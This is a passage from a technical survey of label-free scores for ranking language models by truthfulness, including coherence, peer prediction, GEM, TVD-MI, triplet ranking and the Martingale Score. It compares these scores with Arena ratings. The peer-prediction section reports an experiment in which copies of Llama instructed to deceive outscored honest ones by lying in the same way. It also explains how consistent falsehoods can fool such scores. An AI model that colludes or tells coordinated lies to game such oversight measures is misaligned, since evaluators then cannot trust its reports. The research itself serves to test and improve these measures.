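Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define a closely related score. Put a model's answers a_1, a_2, …, a_n in any order. Coherence adds up the log-probability of each answer given the ones before it:

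coherence = Σ log₂ P(a_i | a_1, …, a_(i−1))

Mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, including those that come later:

mutual predictability = Σ log₂ P(a_i | all the other answers)

The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. One bit is a factor of two in probability, or about 0.69 on the natural-log scale.

The first sum equals the joint log-probability of all the answers, by the chain rule of probability. The second sum counts each connection between two answers twice, once in each direction, so it is not the log-probability of anything in particular. With many answers, the two scores should favour similar sets, because a few more answers change a judge's predictions little when it has already been given many.

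In theory, coherence does not depend on the order of the answers. In practice, a language model can give different totals for different orders, so a validator can average over several random orders. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues say it is unclear how closely such models follow the chain rule.

### The sauces example

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues illustrate coherence with two questions: what sauce do you use for burgers, and what sauce do you dip French fries in? Suppose the judge believes that people's answers have these joint probabilities:

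| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayo** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Fries: other** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

When the two questions are considered separately, mayo is a less likely answer (0.3 for each food) than mustard on burgers or ketchup on fries (0.35 each). But someone who uses mayo on one food always uses it on the other.

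For mayo with both foods, the first answer has probability 0.3 and the second, given the first, has probability 1, so the coherence is log₂ 0.3 + log₂ 1 = −1.74 bits. For mustard and ketchup, it is log₂ 0.35 + log₂ 0.5 = log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 bits.

Mutual predictability is the sum of the base-2 log probabilities of each answer given the other. Each mayo answer is certain given the other, so the total is 0 bits. Mustard and ketchup each have a probability of 0.5 given the other, so their total is −2 bits.

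Mayo wins on both scores, although no sauce is correct and neither calculation uses any fact about the world. The scores depend only on the probabilities the judge assigns to answers occurring together. The arithmetic is the same for questions that do have correct answers, so the scores reflect truth only if those probabilities do.

### From labels to free text

ICM chooses the labels that score best, whereas a truthfulness score takes each model's answers as they are and compares the totals across models. ICM's results are therefore only indirect evidence for such a score. They show that the best-scoring labels for a set of claims tend to be correct, but not that the model with the best-scoring answers is the most truthful.

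The extension to free text in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* creates a new difficulty, because most of the log-probability of a paragraph reflects its length and choice of words. One solution is to measure how much the other answers help. A procedure of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose a group of related questions.
2. Collect each model's answers, asking every question in a separate conversation so that the model cannot copy its earlier answers.
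3. Have the judge compute the log-probability of each answer given only its question.
4. Compute it again with the model's other questions and answers placed first.
5. Subtract the first figure from the second, and average the gains over the answers and groups.

Here is an invented example with three answers from one model, in bits:

| Answer | Tokens | Alone | With the other two | Gain | Gain per token |
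|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −400 | −380 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 400 | −840 | −780 | 60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 100 | −230 | −225 | 5 | 0.05 |

The average gain is 28.3 bits per answer. In the sauces example, the same calculation gives 1.74 bits for mayo with both foods and 0.51 bits for mustard with ketchup.

In one experiment, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues instead subtract the log-probabilities of the separate answers from the coherence of the whole group. For an ideal judge, the result equals the average gain in step 5 when there are two answers, but the two can differ when there are more. When they compared models with Arena ratings, they used coherence without any subtraction. Two scores described as "coherence" may therefore be different quantities.

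### Choosing the judge, the questions and the length adjustment

The same judge must score every model, because log-probabilities from different judges are not comparable. It must also report the probability of text it did not write, which in practice favours models with published weights. It can be weaker than the models it scores. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues used a judge with 0.6 billion parameters to score answers from GPT-5.

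The type of judge matters more. Unlike a pretrained model, a chat model has learned what people like as well as what they write, so it may bring human preferences into a score that is supposed to be independent of them. Even so, pretrained judges have matched Arena's ratings best. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing other judges. With a judge that predicts what people find easy to understand, for example, the same formula would measure legibility. Similarly, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

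The questions must be related closely enough for one answer to bear on another. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues used groups of about five mathematics problems on closely related topics. Answers to unrelated questions share little except style, while a model can score well on nearly identical questions by repeating the same sentences. All the answers must also fit in the judge's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. For longer texts, Wen and colleagues split the data into parts, trained a copy of the model on all but one part, and used that copy to predict the labels in the part left out.

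The score can handle answer length in several ways, which can rank models differently. In the invented example, the average gain per answer is 28.3 bits, the average of the three per-token gains is 0.10, and the total gain divided by the total number of tokens is 0.12. The first favours models that write long answers. The second gives a short answer as much weight as a long one, and the third gives every token the same weight. A validator should choose one before seeing the human ranking, because trying all three and reporting the best would inflate the correlation.

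None of these adjustments removes style, which coherence can strongly reward. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues showed this by having Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then rewrite its answers over 2,048 rounds, each time with its other answers in view. The scientific answers took on the tone of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Still, it shows that answers can become more alike without becoming more accurate.

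A validator can estimate the effect of style by repeating step 4 with the same model's answers to unrelated questions. These answers share the tone and formatting of the related ones but not their subject. If they raise the log-probability almost as much as the related answers do, most of the gain does not come from the model's beliefs fitting together.

### Why coherence might track truth

The simplest argument for this score is that true statements never contradict one another. A model that makes separate mistakes on five related questions will probably contradict itself, which makes its answers harder to predict for a judge that detects the conflict. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues apply this argument to deception. A false proof can look convincing alone, but only if it leaves out the true statements that would expose it, and answers to related questions are likely to include those statements.

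Predictability is only a rough test for contradiction. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which also needs no outcome labels. It checks whether a gambler could make a guaranteed profit by betting against a model's forecasts. If a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it will not, the gambler can sell it both bets for $1.20 in total and pay out only $1, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Low mutual predictability doesn't prove that any answer is wrong, because an answer can be surprising and still be consistent with all the others. A model can also pass the stricter test without being accurate, for example by giving every event and its opposite a 50% chance.

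The second argument is that the judge, a pretrained model, was trained on a huge amount of text, much of it accurate, so it should assign a higher probability to a set of true answers than to most sets of false ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues formalize this by treating coherence as a measure of simplicity. A set of answers with a coherence of −100 bits takes about 100 bits to describe in a code based on the judge's probabilities. Statisticians often prefer simpler explanations because complicated ones can fit known examples by accident.

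Suppose N of the questions, chosen at random, have known answers, and a set of answers takes L bits to describe. With 95% confidence, its accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most:

√((2L + 5.8) / (2N))

For L = 100 and N = 1,000, the limit is 0.32, or 32 percentage points. Free text takes many more bits. The three answers in the invented example need roughly 1,400 bits, so with the same N the limit would be about 118 points, which rules out nothing. With no labelled examples, there is no limit.

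The main theorem guarantees a minimum accuracy when researchers pick answers that fit the labelled examples and are also coherent. This minimum depends on the choice of judge, and is highest when the judge's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available.

The researchers acknowledge that raising a guaranteed minimum is weaker than finding the best method, since a method with the best worst case can still do worse than others on typical problems. They have not experimentally compared coherence with rival measures of simplicity. The theorem also assumes an extremely small probability of failure, far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for answers that take 100 bits to describe, so the guarantee is of little use for predicting ordinary performance.

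Two further gaps matter for a truthfulness score. Pretrained models approximate what people write, including popular misconceptions, and the theorem covers choosing answers with the help of labels, not ranking models without them. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues offer only a conjecture and an informal argument about maximizing coherence alone.

### Consistent falsehoods

One objection to this score is that false beliefs can be fully consistent with one another. A conspiracy theorist's answers may be easier to predict from one another than those of a careful historian who judges each case separately.

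Qiu, Ismail and colleagues reply that the judge's knowledge counts against such answers, because most conspiracy theories contradict the text it learned from. They argue that the full set of true answers must be more probable than a typical set drawn from the judge, though the true answer to each question need not be the most likely one. If the full set isn't more probable, maximizing coherence may favor answers that are consistent but false.

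The sauces example shows how easily this condition can fail. A set of answers drawn at random from the judge has an average coherence of 0.3 × (−1.74) + 0.7 × (−2.51), or −2.28 bits. The correct answers would meet the condition if they were mayo for both questions, with a coherence of −1.74 bits, but would fail it if they were mustard and ketchup, with a coherence of −2.51 bits. Checking the condition requires knowing the correct answers, which users of a label-free score don't have.

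The reply is weaker still for scores that subtract the log-probability of each answer alone, because the subtraction also removes the penalty for being implausible. Suppose only 10% of people use mayo on both foods, and the other four combinations each have a probability of 22.5%. Mayo now has a coherence of −3.32 bits, lower than the −2.15 bits for mustard with ketchup. But its gain from the other answer rises from 1.74 bits to 3.32, while the gain for mustard with ketchup falls to 0.15. If only 1% of people used mayo on both, mayo's gain would be 6.64 bits. A rare belief system whose parts always occur together therefore scores better the rarer it is. Mutual predictability without the subtraction neither rewards nor penalizes rarity, so mayo scores 0 bits in all three cases.

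A widely held falsehood is a problem even without the subtraction. A judge trained on the same church text as LatGPT would predict that someone who puts the Earth at the centre will give matching answers about the planets, the stars and scripture. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues point out that conflict with new observations has often exposed false ideologies, but a fixed set of questions supplies no new observations.

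Experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrapping and several other label-free methods on data in which some feature other than truth stood out. They did not test ICM, but bootstrapping often produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

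One experiment used a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods seem to follow whatever feature is most salient to the model, and agreement with a person is more salient than punctuation.

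Canavan and colleagues used statements by public figures, labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* summarizes a test that mixed mathematics with political claims that have no correct answer. An ideal method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the label-free methods were often equally confident about both. The summary reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are so consistent that a model could predict each one from the others, but they reflect a political position.

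These experiments tested methods for labelling claims, so they don't show how often the same problem distorts a ranking of models. Anyone validating a ranking score can test for this problem directly by having one model answer the questions twice, once normally and once as a committed believer in a false theory that bears on all of them. If the believer's answers score as high as the normal ones, the score doesn't distinguish consistent falsehoods from the truth on those questions.

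## Scoring a model by other models' answers or by its changes of belief

A falsehood that a model repeats consistently is hard to detect from that model's answers alone. Peer prediction compares a model's answers with those of other models, which may not share the falsehood. The Martingale Score measures whether, as a model reasons, its beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned.

### Peer prediction

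Peer prediction began as a way to reward people for reports that nobody can check. Each person's reward depends on how well their report predicts someone else's. Qiu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Each round of their method has three roles:

- **Source.** This is the model that receives the score.
- **Target.** This is another of the models under test.
- **Expert.** This is the judge model, which supplies the probabilities.

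The source's score for the round is the gain in log-probability described earlier:

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.20 before it sees the source's answer. If model A's answer raises this to 0.50, A scores ln(0.50/0.20), or 0.92 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). If model B's answer raises it only to 0.25, B scores 0.22 nats. A source whose answer lowered the probability to 0.10 would score −0.69 nats. Every model serves as both source and target, and its final score is its average as a source. With ten models and three experts, each question takes 270 rounds, since no model is paired with itself.

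The expert first reads three other questions with both models' answers, which are presented as the work of two students, Alice and Bob. These examples show the expert how Bob usually answers. The expert then reads the new question with Alice's answer and assigns a probability to Bob's actual answer. A second run leaves out Alice's answers. Most of the text in each answer is the model's reasoning, so a wrong final line changes the score very little.

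The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert depends more on the source because it cannot solve the problem alone, so the scores of helpful and misleading sources are further apart. A stronger expert can make the scores worse. In one comparison, scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters correlated at 0.19 with the correctness of individual answers, while those from an expert with 7 billion correlated at −0.16.

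Qiu and colleagues say the method works because someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess what mistakes others will make, but someone who gets it wrong cannot guess the right answer. This can't be the whole explanation. For an ideal expert who follows Bayes' rule, model A's answer raises the log-probability of model B's answer by exactly as much as B's raises A's, so two models compared only with each other would tie. With three or more models, the one whose answers share the most information with the others' answers would score highest. Qiu and colleagues could often tell an honest model from a deceptive one with only two participants, presumably because real experts depart from Bayes' rule.

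### The incentive theorem

The main theoretical attraction of peer prediction is a theorem that honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A model cannot raise its expected score by reporting something other than its private answer if all the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that the models and the expert agree on how likely every combination of private answers is.

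An invented example shows how this works. Two models answer a yes/no question. Each privately favours "yes" half the time, and their private answers match 80% of the time. The expert knows this, so it gives a probability of 0.8 to the target repeating whatever the source answered. An honest source therefore earns 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19 nats on average. The other rows follow in the same way:

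| What the source reports | What the target reports | Source's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Its private answer | Its private answer | 0.19 |
| Always "yes" | Its private answer | −0.22 |
| The opposite of its private answer | Its private answer | −0.64 |
| The opposite of its private answer | The opposite of its private answer | 0.19 |

The general proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The inequality implies that altering an answer without adding new information cannot make it more informative about someone else's answer.

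In the last row, both models lie and score as well as they would if both were honest. The theorem allows such ties. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) states this exception for a related score, under which honesty is optimal only up to a permutation (a consistent relabelling of the answers). *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that in the original form of peer prediction, uninformative reports can score at least as high as honest ones. The version for language models avoids this because uninformative answers score zero once the expert knows they are uninformative.

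The theorem also applies only to models that are optimized for the score, either through training or by working out how to maximize it as they answer. Most models in a ranking are not optimized in either way. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to justify scoring ordinary models. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees honesty but not truth, since a model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is still being honest.

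### Different priors, collusion and shared errors

Models trained on different data will not share a prior. A second theorem replaces the shared prior with a weaker assumption, that the priors of the models and the experts are independent draws from one population. A lie designed to suit one expert's expectations then tends to fail with the others, so honesty is close to optimal in a large and varied pool. (The theorem covers a slight variant of the method, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.)

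Let ε be the most that a model could gain by dishonesty, and let δ be the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of models and the number of experts must each be at least:

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how strongly one model's answer can bear on another's, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a question with four options requires about 1,500 models and 1,500 experts, and free text of up to about a thousand characters requires about 1.6 million of each. Qiu and colleagues used only a handful in their experiments, so the theorem gives a reason to expect variety to help but does not guarantee it for a pool of realistic size.

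Neither theorem covers collusion, because both consider a single model that turns dishonest while the rest stay honest. Several models that lie in the same way can make one another's lies easier to predict, even without communicating. Qiu and colleagues gave some of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B the same instruction to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones when they made up at least half of the group.

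Shared errors are a more common problem, because models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong, so a pool of leading models may be less varied than it looks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right.

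Peer prediction can reward a shared mistake much more when the expert initially gives it a low probability. If the expert already gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.95, a source that repeats it can score at most ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats. Suppose instead that the expert gives the target's wrong answer a probability of 0.20, and a source's identical mistake raises this to 0.80. That source scores 1.39 nats, while a source with the right answer might lower the probability to 0.10 and score −0.69. A validator can reduce this risk by choosing models from different families, but this does not help with a mistake that all of them make.

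### Scores based on mutual information

Averaged over many questions, the peer prediction score estimates mutual information, the amount that one model's answers reveal about another's. GEM, introduced by Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, uses the same subtraction but compares a model's answers with human ones, which need not be especially good. GPT-4o first rewrites both texts in a standard style, so that shared phrasing adds little to the score. A variant called GEM-S also shows the judge a synopsis, such as the abstract of a paper under review, before it computes either probability, so that a review gains little by repeating the abstract. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, the basic score had a rank correlation of 0.30 with an instructor's grades. Rewriting raised this to 0.43, and adding the synopsis raised it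 to 0.48. The references must come from humans because GPT-4o could rank first just by resembling its own writing if it had written all of them.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) describes a later score, TVD-MI, that needs no token probabilities, so the judge can be any model that returns text. The judge sees matched and mismatched pairs of answers and decides whether both answers in each pair come from the same source, such as one news article. If it recognises 90% of the matched pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. The score cannot exceed 1, which limits how far manipulation can inflate it. Comparing every pair of models on every item takes many evaluations, but *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) reproduced the full ranking almost exactly (ρ = 0.97) from about a third of them by treating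 each score as a model's ability minus the item's difficulty.

Robertson and Koyejo stress that their score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. News summaries that invented a conspiracy theory scored 0.62, almost as high as the human reference summaries at 0.64, presumably because they kept enough names and details from the article. A model could also raise its score by including more details from the source, whether or not they are useful. The method is best suited to summaries and translations. It works less well for philosophical questions, because two answers to the same question are easy to match by topic even if both are wrong.

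### Triplet ranking

In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) rank models without a fixed judge. They take models three at a time and have each one judge the other two, for example by how closely their answers match its own. If two models both rate the third as worse, they treat it as the worst of the three. They repeat this over many triplets to rank all the models. One version gives more weight to judges that rank highly.

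Suppose three models are right on 90%, 80% and 50% of questions. The two better models must both be right on at least 70%, because 90 + 80 − 100 = 70. They therefore agree on at least 70% of their answers. The worst model can match either of them on at most 50%, plus any questions where both give the same wrong answer. The method is certain to identify the worst model if such shared errors affect fewer than 20% of questions. In general, the condition is:

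accuracy of the worst model < sum of the other two accuracies − 1 − share of questions with the same wrong answer

The method may still work when the condition fails, but it performed poorly when Dhurandhar and colleagues simulated questions with very few possible answers. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always identical, so weak models' errors count in each other's favor.

### Why a Bayesian's change of belief is unpredictable

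The Martingale Score relies on a property of ideal Bayesian reasoning instead of comparisons between models. Under such reasoning, a belief may change a great deal, but the starting belief does not predict the direction of the change.

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and is about to read a committee report. Such reports are favourable for 90% of bills that pass and 30% of bills that don't. The chance of a favourable report is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. By Bayes' rule, a favourable report would raise the forecaster's belief to about 82%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to about 18%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the chance of each report, is 0.66 × 82% + 0.34 × 18%, which is the original 60%. If the forecaster expected the report to raise the belief to 70% on average, the belief should already be 70%.

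He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this property with a regression across many questions:

change of belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope β₁. For an ideal Bayesian, its expected value is zero. Suppose a model begins three questions with beliefs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and ends with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8:

| Starting belief | Final belief | Change | Starting belief minus its average |
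|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The slope is the sum of the products of the last two columns divided by the sum of the squares of the last column, which is (0.02 + 0 + 0.02)/(0.04 + 0 + 0.04), or 0.5. The model became more confident in whatever it already leaned towards, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the score to agents that make a series of decisions, interprets this as over-reaction. Because the ideal slope is zero, a validator should rank models by their distance from zero, not by the raw slope.

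A slope of zero does not prove that a model reasons well. A model whose beliefs never change has a slope of zero, however wrong it is. So does a model that raises every belief by 0.1, although its changes are perfectly predictable. The constant β₀ would reveal that error, but the score does not include β₀.

A positive slope can also come from sound reasoning that starts from cautious beliefs. Suppose a model starts at 0.3 on questions where the answer is "yes" only 10% of the time, and at 0.7 on questions where it is "yes" 90% of the time. Sound arguments would tend to lower the first belief and raise the second, so the slope would be positive even though the model was getting closer to the truth. The score therefore works best when starting beliefs are neither too cautious nor too confident. He et al. found that larger slopes went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that sound reasoning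 from cautious beliefs does not explain most of their results.

### Reading beliefs off the text

A language model's stated confidence is often unreliable, so He and colleagues use a judge model, usually GPT-4o. The judge receives the question and the model's reasoning, divided into steps. After each step, it estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". He and colleagues compute the score by comparing the probabilities before and after the steps.

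He and colleagues describe these numbers as the beliefs that a model expresses, but they prompt the judge for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The first entry in the list is left blank to record the judge's belief before any reasoning. The score therefore depends partly on what GPT-4o believes and how it reacts to another model's arguments.

The judge also receives the whole list at once. The prompt instructs it to use only the current and earlier steps, but the later steps may still influence its early estimates. Suppose an ideal reasoner starts at 0.5 on every question, then ends at 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest, so its changes can't be predicted from its starting belief. If the ending shifts the judge's first estimates to 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, high starting beliefs will appear to rise and low ones to fall, and the reasoner will look entrenched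 because of the judge's mistake.

Random errors have the opposite effect. When the judge happens to record a starting belief that is too high, the next estimate will usually be lower. If random errors account for 10% of the variation in recorded starting beliefs, and the errors at the start and end are unrelated, an ideal Bayesian would score about −0.1. This is as large as many of the slopes that He and colleagues report, so differences between models scored by the same judge are more informative than the slopes themselves.

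He and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against two people, whose estimates correlated with the model's at 0.88 and 0.72. Estimates from three other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78. The human checks covered only about 20 questions each, and if reading the same list led all the judges to make the same error, their agreement would not reveal it.

### What the Martingale Score found

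The main experiments covered six models, all now outdated, and three kinds of question. The first kind was forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, sites where people predict future events. The second came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. For the third, models decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews.

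The models answered with no special instructions, with a prompt to think critically about their own opinion, or with a prompt to argue only for their existing belief. When they reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had a positive slope. These are the averages over the six models:

| Domain | No special prompt | Critical-thinking prompt | Prompt to defend the existing belief |
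|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Paper review | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The figures are for a single reasoning step, so a small bias can build up over a long answer. Slopes were lowest in forecasting, where questions have factual answers, and higher in the two domains that depend on judgement. Entrenchment may therefore be worst where there are no known answers to check against.

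The prompts had a clear effect only in forecasting, where an instruction to defend the existing belief doubled the average slope. In paper review, the same instruction produced all three negative slopes. This casts some doubt on the slope as a measure of entrenchment, because a model told to ignore opposing arguments should look more entrenched. The critical-thinking prompt made little difference outside forecasting.

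Differences between models were small, so many of them would be hard to rank by this score. After adjusting for domain, prompt and style of reasoning, He and colleagues found that only DeepSeek R1 was clearly less entrenched than the rest. Without a special prompt, however, GPT-4o's average slope for step-by-step reasoning was about the same as R1's, at 0.05.

He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each question from opposite sides. Their regression suggests that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but the effect depends on the domain. None of the 18 slopes for debates about forecasts differed significantly from zero. In paper review, all 18 slopes were positive, so debate did not prevent entrenchment. Those without a special prompt averaged 0.12, compared with 0.09 for step-by-step reasoning.

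### What each score would miss

The table includes mutual predictability for comparison.

| Score | What it assumes | What it needs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual predictability | True answers fit together in ways the judge can predict | One model's answers to related questions, and a judge with token probabilities | False beliefs that fit together |
| Peer prediction | Truthful answers help to predict other models' answers | Several varied models, and a judge with token probabilities | Errors that most models share, and lies that several models tell in the same way |
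| GEM | Good answers reveal what human answers contain | Human answers to the same tasks, a model to rewrite the texts, and a judge with token probabilities | Errors that the human writers also make |
| TVD-MI | Faithful answers about one source share recognisable details | Several models' answers about the same sources, and a judge that returns text | Inventions that keep enough of the source's details |
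| Triplet ranking | Good models agree with each other more than with a bad one | At least three models, and a way to compare their answers | A bad model whose errors match those of its judges |
| Martingale Score | Starting beliefs are well calibrated, and the judge reads them accurately | Visible reasoning on many questions, and a judge that estimates beliefs | False beliefs that never change, and a final answer that contradicts honest reasoning |

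## How closely label-free scores have matched human rankings

Of the scores designed to measure truth, only mutual predictability and the closely related coherence score seem to have published results showing that they match Arena's ratings. Several automatic rankings that are not designed to measure truth also match those ratings closely, so a match is limited evidence that a score measures truth.

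### Mutual predictability and Arena ratings

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports a "surprisingly strong correlation" between Arena ratings and the mutual predictability of models' free-text answers. Its text gives neither the coefficient nor the number of models. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues describe what is probably the same experiment in more detail:

1. They chose eight models from Arena and collected each model's answers to a set of open-ended research questions that they had put together themselves.
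2. A judge model computed the coherence of each model's answers. They reversed the sign, so a lower figure means more predictable answers.
3. They calculated the correlation between the eight figures and the eight Arena ratings.
4. They repeated the second and third steps with judges of different types and sizes, all from the Qwen3 family.

The sign is reversed, so a perfect match would be −1. The paper plots each judge's correlation against the judge's size, but its text does not list the values or name the eight models. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Every judge scored the same eight models, so one unusual model could shift all the results.

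The post and the paper should count as one result. Both compare the same three types of judge, find the same order among them and plot the correlations so that lower is better. Tianyi Qiu, the paper's first author, has also been an Anthropic AI Safety Fellow, according to Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu*. The post comes from the same fellowship program.

The correlation in the paper is Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Unlike Spearman's ρ, it depends on the size of the gaps between models. In the invented four-model table used earlier to explain ρ, the score swapped the top two models, which lowered ρ to 0.8. Pearson's r for the same figures is 0.94, because the two swapped models had similar ratings and the weakest model was far behind on both measures. A few very weak models can therefore produce a high r even if the score orders the leading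 models badly.

### Preference under the name of truthfulness

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues call the correlation "coherence-truthfulness agreement" in the chart's caption and also call it accuracy when discussing the results. But they compared coherence only with Arena ratings, so the chart shows agreement with voters and includes no measure of truth. Someone who saw the chart without reading the method could easily mistake it for a test against correct answers.

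The label-free scores are based on answers to research questions, while Arena's ratings reflect whatever visitors asked. A match between them must therefore come from something that carries over from one kind of question to the other. Truthfulness might carry over, but so would general ability, which makes stronger models score higher on most tests.

The post reports that the traits of the questions and the length and style of the answers do not explain the correlation, but its text does not describe how the researchers adjusted for them. Length may have weakened the correlation, because long answers lower coherence but tend to win votes. A per-token score could instead favor long answers, because their later parts are often easier to predict. The post does not rule out general ability as an explanation.

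### The type and size of the judge

The choice of judge made a large difference. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues compared base (pretrained) models, chat models and reasoning models, which developers train on reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

Small base, chat and reasoning judges matched Arena about equally well. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues suggest that small models of every type capture little more than basic grammar, logic and common sense. As the judges grew, base models matched Arena better and chat models matched it worse, with reasoning models in between. The post reports that larger reasoning models also matched Arena worse, which the paper does not state.

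The post attributes this to pretraining and training on reasoning tasks rewarding truth, while chat training rewards preference. As a judge grows, it uses its extra capacity to store either knowledge that helps find the truth or distractions such as response style.

This explanation is plausible, but Arena's ratings measure preference, so one might expect a judge trained on people's preferences to match them best. The explanation works only if the ratings depend more on truth than on the tastes that chat judges have learned. A simpler possibility is that a chat model has learned to write in a particular way, and gives a low probability to any answer written differently, whatever the answer claims. A larger chat model may have learned this style more thoroughly. If so, chat judges are unreliable, and their failure is not evidence that base judges track truth.

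Base models match Arena best when used as judges, even though they lack the chat training that could have taught them to recognise what voters like. This weakens the objection that the score matches Arena only because of that training.

The advice to use a large base judge rests on a comparison with Arena's ratings, so anyone who follows it is relying on human votes to choose the judge. As with the length adjustment, keeping whichever judge matches best inflates the correlation, so the match would need to hold on models that weren't used to choose the judge.

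The post also reports signs that the scores of a judge that gives verdicts match Arena ratings better after more rounds of bootstrapping. It offers this as a sign of better judging, again with Arena as the standard.

### The web-prediction score

The same researchers also tried a score that failed. It was meant to catch vague answers that nobody could disprove and that predict nothing about the world. The score measures how much better a predictor model predicts information from outside sources, such as the results of a web search on the question, when it is given the tested model's answer. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* lists what appears to be the same measure under the name "World-in-the-loop".

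This score is in principle more closely connected to truth than mutual predictability, because it compares answers with something other than language model output. But its correlation with Arena ratings was zero, and different predictor models agreed little about the scores.

According to the post, misleading associations between individual tokens may have made the probabilities meaningless. Suppose a model wrongly answers that a drug prevents migraines, and a web page reports a trial in which the drug did no better than a placebo. The answer still helps the predictor predict the page, because both texts contain words like "migraine", "dose" and "placebo". If the shared vocabulary saves 30 bits and a correct conclusion would save only 2 more, the score mostly measures vocabulary.

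Arena's own audit found only a weak link between preference and the truth of models' claims, so even a good measure of factual usefulness might have correlated little with votes. A zero correlation with Arena would therefore not have been enough to reject the score. The disagreement between predictors is more damaging because it shows a fault in the score without relying on voters.

That disagreement could also explain the zero correlation. Suppose the scores from two equally good predictors correlate at only 0.2 and their errors are unrelated. Either score could then correlate at most √0.2, or about 0.45, with anything else. Even if true quality correlated at 0.6 with Arena ratings, the expected correlation between the score and those ratings would be about 0.27, which would be easy to miss in a comparison of eight or ten models. Anyone validating a score should therefore check that different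 judges agree before comparing it with a human ranking.

Mutual predictability does not fully pass this check either. If a large base judge and a large chat judge match the same ratings to different degrees, they must be scoring the models differently. For example, if one judge's scores correlate with Arena at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, their scores can correlate with each other at no more than about 0.69. Shared vocabulary could affect mutual predictability too.

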